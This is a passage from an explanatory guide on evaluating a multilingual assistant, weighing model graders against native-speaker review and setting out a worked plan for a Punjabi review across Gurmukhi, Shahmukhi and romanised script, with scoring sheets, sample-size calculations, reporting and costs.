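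Agreement in one study can't replace a check in another, as the results for Telugu show. Garg and colleagues' two graders had a kappa of at least 0.86 with each other in every language, but the Telugu reviewer's kappa with the main grader was only 0.56. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, however, Telugu was the language where graders agreed with people almost as much as with each other, with a gap of 0.005 compared with 0.227 in Bengali. The task, the grader and the reviewer all affect the result, so no single figure describes how well models grade Telugu.

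Model graders can also share mistakes with the models they grade. A model that learned its Punjabi largely from translated English may write a stilted sentence and then approve the same sentence in another model's answer. This can happen even if the model doesn't favour its own work. Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign that graders preferred answers from their own model family, although Samiksha's graders showed some signs of this preference.

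Training didn't remove the shared mistakes. On health answers from Samiksha's pilot, it made three open models use more of the rating scale but hardly brought their judgements closer to people's. Showing Sarvam-M examples of human ratings worked best, but its correlation of 0.18 was still very low, as was the 0.12 for GPT-5.5 (2026).

### What graders save

Model graders are still attractive because human rating takes so long. Garg and colleagues had 47,880 responses to label, which would take one person about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, at one minute each. Their native speakers reviewed 1,600 labels across five languages, which would take about 27 hours at the same pace.

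A model grader can also apply the same instructions to every new version of an assistant, while human reviewers get tired, leave or become stricter. This works best with an open model whose weights the team can keep, because companies can change a model behind an API without notice. A change in scores might then come from the grader instead of the assistant.

Repeatability doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a new version of an assistant gives more complete answers but sounds much more like translated English. A grader that detects only the first change will score the new version higher, and grading another 10,000 answers will only make the wrong result look more certain.

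How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A grader with a kappa of 0.9 could reasonably count refusals in Hindi, with people occasionally checking a sample. It could probably also check IndQA-style criteria, such as whether an answer about pensions names the right office, once native speakers had confirmed that it recognises the correct answer in different wordings and spellings. With agreement like that on Bashkir language quality, developers shouldn't use the grader's scores to choose which model to release.

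Developers can't yet rely on other studies for a figure on how well model graders do in Punjabi. Mukherjee and colleagues had to leave out Pariksha's Punjabi data because it had only one grader, whose labels were faulty, and Garg and colleagues didn't test Punjabi. In romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, the reference grader in *The Invisible Gap* differed from native speakers by about 4 points out of 12. A grader that does well in Gurmukhi could easily do worse in Shahmukhi or romanised Punjabi, so developers need to check it separately in each script.

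## How to run a native-speaker review of a Punjabi assistant

Suppose a non-profit is building a WhatsApp assistant that answers questions about pensions, identity papers, hospital schemes and emergency services for Punjabi speakers in India and Pakistan. Before launch, it wants to know how often the answers are good enough to use, whether that depends on the script, and which answers could hurt someone. The service is invented, as are all figures about it except those from named studies.

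### Collecting the questions

The team starts with real questions from helpline records and office counters, and removes names and phone numbers. Translating English questions would be quicker but could distort the results. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, machine-translated prompts into another language and back, then had GPT-4o compare two models' answers. With the original prompts, Aya Expanse 8B's win rate was 18 points higher than Gemma 2 9B's on average. With the translated prompts, its lead was 20 to 32 points, depending on the translation system.

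The team collects 410 questions in each country, and Punjabi speakers write every question in Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and romanised Punjabi. People who normally text in Latin letters should type the romanised versions on their phones, because transliteration software would make the spelling too regular. The writers use the same words in all three versions where they can. If a word would sound foreign to readers of one script, they replace it in that version and log the change. The team can then check whether the script gap is larger for questions with replaced words.

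Writers also tidy questions without meaning to, so the team keeps a second set of 200 messages as users typed them, except for personal details. In *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram quotes a message to a chatbot for cataract patients in Bengaluru: "How long should saving not be done after surgery?" The patient presumably meant shaving, and most writers would have corrected it. The second set shows how the assistant handles real typing, but it can't measure a script gap because each message exists in only one script.

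Each question's record has separate fields for the script and the country where the user needs the answer. A romanised message could come from India or Pakistan, and someone typing in Gurmukhi might live in Canada. If the live service can identify the country from the user's phone number, the test should give the assistant the same information. Otherwise, reviewers should accept a response in which the assistant asks where the user lives or covers both India and Pakistan.

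The assistant answers each version in a new chat, with the settings it will have after launch. Settings can change which model looks better. In Kreutzer and colleagues' Japanese comparison, Qwen2.5 7B beat Aya Expanse 8B by 10 points at temperature 0 but lost by 43 points at temperature 1.

Few people in India type in Shahmukhi and few in Pakistan type in Gurmukhi, so the team has people review only a random 100 answers for each of those combinations:

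| Source of the question | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 410 | 100 | 410 |
| Pakistan | 100 | 410 | 410 |

The two smaller groups help separate the effect of script from the effect of country. Without them, a low score in Shahmukhi could just mean that the assistant knows less about Pakistan. The 200 unedited messages bring the total to 2,040 answers to review.

### Whom to recruit

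The team recruits 12 reviewers, six from each country, who grew up speaking Punjabi and often text in Latin letters. Eight read one native script, and the other four, two from each country, read both Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi. These four review every version of the 200 questions that need all three scripts. People who read both native scripts are hard to find, but university Punjabi departments are a good place to look.

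The reviewers should resemble the service's users, so they shouldn't all be teachers or translators. *PPI in LifeMap-QUEST* describes a British health project that used ChatGPT to translate patient information into Gujarati. Community contributors found the language too technical to follow easily, a problem a professional translator might have missed.

Ordinary users often can't tell whether an answer about pension law is right, so the team also needs subject experts from each country, such as a nurse and a pensions officer. Before seeing any answers, the experts list what a good answer to each question must contain. But they shouldn't be the only judges. In *Spotlighting healthcare frontline workers´ perceptions on artificial intelligence across the globe*, specialists in Pakistan often rated the content of maternal-health answers from Meditron-70B, a medical model, as very good, but they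 criticised the Urdu of all four models tested. A single mark would have mixed those two opinions.

### Marking errors before scoring

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used method for evaluating machine translation, trained specialists mark every error and record its type and severity. The usual formula deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error.

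*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method. Reviewers mark each error as minor or major without naming its type, use a special tag for missing content, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Minor errors involve style, grammar or word choice, while major errors seriously change the meaning or make the text hard to use. In a test on English-to-German translations, the typical reviewer took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM. The method also doesn't need MQM specialists, who earned twice the hourly rate.

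The evidence on reliability is less clear. Scores from two groups of reviewers correlated at 0.48 under the simpler method and 0.28 under MQM, but the two MQM groups used different software, which probably lowered their agreement. When the same reviewers repeated the work two months later, their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.40 and 0.19, respectively. Kocmi and colleagues say their method did better on every such measure, but by Kendall's tau its repeated scores were less consistent than MQM's (0.149 against 0.207).

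The non-profit's reviewers also mark errors first. This makes them read closely and shows the developers which words caused trouble. The team doesn't turn the marks into a score, because a long answer would lose more points than a short one of the same quality. In Kocmi and colleagues' test, the scores reviewers chose themselves also matched independent MQM scores better than scores calculated from their error marks did.

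Translation reviewers can find missing content by checking the original text. An assistant's answer has no original, so the experts' lists take its place.

### The scoring sheet

Error marks don't show what kind of failure occurred, so the reviewers and experts also fill in a short sheet:

| Quality | Judge | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Expert | True for the place described | Small error that wouldn't change what the user does | Error that would change what the user does |
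| Completeness | Expert | Everything on the expert's list | Lacks something useful | Lacks something essential |
| Script | Reviewer and software | The script the user needs | A few stray words in another script | Mostly in another script |
| Register | Reviewer | Natural for this user | Clear, but stiff or foreign | Rude or hard to follow |
| Local fit | Reviewer and expert | Works where the user lives | Too general, or only partly usable there | Written for another place, or impossible to follow there |

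The expert separately rates how much harm following the answer could cause. The levels are none, minor (such as a wasted phone call), serious (such as a lost payment) and severe (danger to someone's health, safety or freedom). An answer is acceptable if it has no zeros and the possible harm is minor at most.

In Sitaram's example of poor local fit, a police officer with sore knees asks for exercises, and the chatbot suggests a Nordic track (a ski-exercise machine) and wall-mounted bars. The advice may be medically sound, but an Indian police officer is unlikely to have this equipment.

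Now suppose someone in Lahore types *abbu nu saah nahi aa reya, ambulance layi kehra number milawan?* ("Dad can't breathe, what number do I dial for an ambulance?"). The assistant replies *kirpa karke 108 te call karo, eh seva muft hai ate 24 ghante chaldi hai* ("please call 108, this service is free and runs 24 hours"). The answer scores as follows:

| Quality | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | The statement is true of Indian Punjab |
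| Completeness | 1 | Doesn't say what to do while waiting, such as helping him sit upright |
| Script | 2 | Latin letters, like the question |
| Register | 1 | *Kirpa karke* and *seva* sound Indian; a Pakistani would more likely say *meharbani kar ke* |
| Local fit | 0 | The ambulance number in Lahore is 1122 |
| Harm | Severe | The family could lose time in an emergency |

These scores add up to 6 out of 10, which would make a dangerous answer look mediocre. The team therefore never adds them up, and this answer fails because of its poor local fit and the possible harm. It still gets full marks for correctness, so the developers can see that the assistant had accurate information but applied it to the wrong country. The same answer would be acceptable for a user in Ludhiana.

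### Blinding, order and training

Reviewers shouldn't know which model or version wrote an answer, how anyone else scored it or what result the team expects. They also shouldn't see a score given by a model, because even people who try to ignore it may give a score closer to it. The reviewers in *The Invisible Gap* did see such scores.

The team can't hide an answer's script from reviewers, but it can shuffle the answers so that nobody reads all the Gurmukhi ones while fresh and all the romanised ones when tired. It should also show each answer as it would appear on a phone.

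The same two reviewers judge every version of a question, so a strict reviewer lowers the scores of all scripts equally. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to simulate repeated studies. They found that rankings of translation systems were more stable when one person judged every system's version of the same text. They also recommend giving all reviewers equal workloads.

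Showing the versions side by side may make the review faster. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with English-to-Japanese translations by different systems. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two reviewers' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. However, translations scored slightly lower when a stronger one was on the same screen.

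This layout would suit a comparison of two versions of the assistant in the same script. Using it to compare scripts would be a mistake, because a reviewer might mark down a romanised answer for lacking a detail in the Gurmukhi answer beside it, when a real user would see only one of them. The team therefore leaves at least a week between script versions of the same question.

Reviewers first score 20 practice answers and discuss them with the team, which rewrites any part of the sheet that reviewers interpret differently. Zouhar and colleagues found that clearer guidelines, a better tutorial and a scale with fixed steps reduced the average difference between reviewers from 15.9 to 13.4 points, even when reviewers saw one translation at a time.

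During the review, the team mixes in a few answers with planted errors, such as a wrong helpline number. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, and reviewers scored the original higher in 86% of cases. A reviewer who misses most planted errors may need more training or shorter sessions. The team leaves the planted answers out of the results.

### Two reviewers and their disagreements

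Riley and colleagues recommend only one rating per item, because a fixed budget then covers twice as many items as it would with two. That makes sense when experienced professionals are rating translations to rank systems. But the non-profit's reviewers are new to the work, and the non-profit also wants to know whether each answer is safe to send.

A small study of medical consent forms shows the risk of using one reviewer. In *Comparative Evaluation of Gemini 3.0- and ChatGPT 5.0-Generated Regional Language Informed Consent*, two people scored Hindi forms for five eye operations. One gave Gemini's forms 0.8 points more than ChatGPT's on average, and the other gave ChatGPT's 1.1 points more. Both differences were statistically significant, so either reviewer's scores alone would have shown a clear winner. The combined averages were almost equal, at 7.85 for Gemini and 8.00 for ChatGPT.

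The non-profit's two reviewers score each answer independently, and the team calculates kappa from these scores before anyone discusses them. A reviewer who overlooked a sentence can then correct their score. If the reviewers disagree about a fact, the expert decides.

Many disagreements about register have no right answer. One reviewer may want a formal Punjabi word for "application", while another finds the English word more natural. A reviewer from Lahore may object to wording that sounds fine in Multan. The team keeps both scores and records the reason for the disagreement, and a third reviewer decides only whether the answer is acceptable. Averaging the scores would hide regional differences, such as every Multan reviewer objecting to wording that Lahore reviewers like.

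Forcing reviewers to agree on register would be unrealistic. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the errors that different groups of annotators marked in the same German and English translations. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors and 0.00 for register errors, although register errors were rare.

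### How many questions does the review need?

To compare Gurmukhi with romanised Punjabi, only questions that pass in one script and fail in the other are informative. Suppose the team expects 12% of questions to pass only in Gurmukhi and 6% only in romanised form. The formula for McNemar's test, as given in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, is

n = [(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)) ÷ g]²

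where d is the share of questions that pass in only one script (0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18) and g is the gap (0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the review would detect a gap of this size four times out of five. These are also the default settings in Stata's *power pairedproportions*. The result is

n = [(1.96 × 0.424 + 0.84 × 0.420) ÷ 0.06]² ≈ 390

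The team collects 410 questions per country because it expects to lose about 5% to failed replies or unclear questions, leaving about 390. Having two reviewers per answer makes each result more reliable but doesn't increase the sample size, because both reviewers judge the same questions.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Pass only in Gurmukhi | Pass only in romanised form | Gap | Questions needed |
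|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 6 points | about 215 |
| 12% | 6% | 6 points | about 390 |
| 15% | 9% | 6 points | about 520 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | about 155 |

The first three rows have the same gap, but the review needs more questions when the assistant is less consistent. A pilot with 50 questions would give a rough estimate of d. Without a pilot, the team can use the highest possible d, which is the sum of the expected failure rates. With failure rates of 10% in Gurmukhi and 16% in romanised form, that is 26%, and the review would need about 565 questions. Auma, Mweu and colleagues (2023) used this cautious approach in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* to plan a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, and added 5% for people who might not take part.

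Comparing all three scripts takes three tests instead of one. With the Bonferroni correction, the 12% and 6% example would need about 520 questions in every script, so the team treats its 100-answer groups as exploratory. The team should also use the standard or "mid-p" version of McNemar's test because, according to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions are considerably less likely to detect a real difference.

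### Reporting the results

Suppose the team ends up with 390 complete questions from each country, and gets these results:

| Group | Acceptable | 95% interval | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Gurmukhi | 90% | 87–93% | 2 |
| India, romanised | 78% | 74–82% | 6 |
| Pakistan, Shahmukhi | 74% | 70–78% | 9 |
| Pakistan, romanised | 66% | 61–70% | 15 |

Among the Indian questions, 66 passed only in Gurmukhi and 19 only in romanised form. The gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 17, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

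To estimate how often Indian users will get an acceptable answer, the team weights each script by how much people use it. If 64% of messages are romanised, as in the Punjabi sample from the maternal-health service, and the rest are in Gurmukhi, the estimate is

0.36 × 90% + 0.64 × 78% ≈ 82%

A simple average of the two scripts would give 84%. The weighted figure would be 85% if 40% of messages were romanised and 79% if 90% were, so the team should replace the 64% share with the one from its own records once it has them.

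Weighting also assumes that people ask similar questions in both scripts, and that the romanised test questions are as hard to read as real messages. The unedited messages provide a check. If only 44 of 64 romanised messages (69%) got acceptable answers, the 82% would probably be too high, although a sample of 64 has a margin of error of about 11 points.

The weighted average leaves out Pakistan, where romanised questions got the worst answers, a third of them unacceptable. The team should report that result beside the average and investigate whether the assistant is confusing the two countries.

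The team should count severe errors separately, because good answers to other people don't make up for them. Six in 390 is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 3.3%. If the service received 10,000 romanised messages a month from India, about 150 of the answers would be dangerous, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 330. The team should read every dangerous answer found in the review and fix the cause before launch.

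These intervals cover the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the choice of reviewers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests that the choice of reviewers can matter a lot. When its analysis accounted for each rater's habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for a dataset on toxic language and from 40 to 100 for one on the safety of chatbot conversations. Those tasks are unusually subjective, but the non-profit should still treat small differences in register with caution.

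Kreutzer and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts, settings, model versions, outputs and scores. Sitaram advises against releasing a test that will inform important decisions, because models may later train on it. The non-profit could publish its scoring sheet, settings, results and a fifth of the questions, and keep the other questions private for later reviews.

### Where model graders can help

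Simple software can check which script each answer uses. A model grader can then flag possible problems that need more judgement, such as a missing deadline or an organisation from the wrong country, for a person to check.

Model graders are better at finding major errors than minor ones. Almaghout and colleagues tested four models from 2025 and 2026 as translation graders. On major errors, the models' agreement with people was between 0.31 and 0.43, close to the 0.45 agreement between people. On minor errors, it was only 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 between people.

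The model graders also failed to notice when a translation was in the wrong variety of a language. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human graders gave these zero, as the instructions required, but the models had the same instructions and gave them high scores because the meaning was accurate. A model might just as easily approve an answer that puts Indian wording into Shahmukhi letters, so native speakers should judge register themselves.

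Model graders can also help find problems in the human scores. In the same study, two rounds of human scores for English-to-Hindi translations barely agreed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using such differences to identify rounds that need checking. This is sensible as long as nobody assumes that the round closer to the model is right. In the Egyptian case, the people who disagreed with the models were the ones who had followed the instructions.

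Between human reviews, the team could use a grader to check each update for new errors, after comparing the grader's judgments with the reviewers' in each script. General-purpose graders may not agree closely enough with the reviewers. Kreutzer and colleagues tested four models on Chatbot Arena data in 18 languages and found that the models' agreement with users' choices was only 0.20 to 0.28 (Krippendorff's alpha).

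### When to retest

The team should repeat the review whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the search system, and at least every six months, since companies can update a model without notice. If only a pension rule or phone number changes, the team can retest just the affected questions.

A retest could use 100 of the old questions and 100 new ones, because developers may have tuned the assistant to the old set. The team should also mix in 40 old answers without telling the reviewers. If these score lower than before, the reviewers have probably become stricter, so a lower score for the new version may not mean it is worse.

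### Cost and the case for a smaller review

The full review takes about 460 hours, assuming 3 minutes for a reviewer to judge an answer, 2 minutes for an expert and 10 minutes to write a question in every script needed. A smaller one might cover 100 questions from one country in two scripts, with four reviewers:

| Work | Full review (hours) | Smaller review (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | 137 | 17 |
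| Training | 36 | 12 |
| Two reviewers per answer | 204 | 20 |
| Expert checks | 68 | 7 |
| Settling disagreements | 15 | 2 |
| **Total** | **460** | **58** |

At an average of 600 rupees an hour, the full review would cost 276,000 rupees and the smaller one about 35,000. The team could save about 76 hours on the full review by having one reviewer check every answer and a second check a random quarter of them. It shouldn't send only the failed answers to a second reviewer, because that would correct unfair failures but not undeserved passes, and make the assistant look better than it is.

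With 100 questions, the smaller review would have only a 29% chance of detecting the 6-point script gap in the original plan, though it could reliably detect a gap of about 12 points. Many published comparisons have even smaller samples. Gawande and Singh, for example, had people rate 10 conversations per language in each script. The native-script advantage they found in Kannada, 1.3 points on a five-point scale, may well be real, but a developer can learn almost nothing from the 0.1-point advantage in Tamil.

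A small review is much better at finding common faults than at measuring the script gap. If a problem affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one example. A non-profit on a small budget should start with the smaller review, fix what it finds, and pay for the full one only if it needs to know the size of the script gap. But if the smaller review finds no severe errors in 100 romanised answers, the true rate could still be as much as 3%, which would be far too high for a service that handles emergencies.
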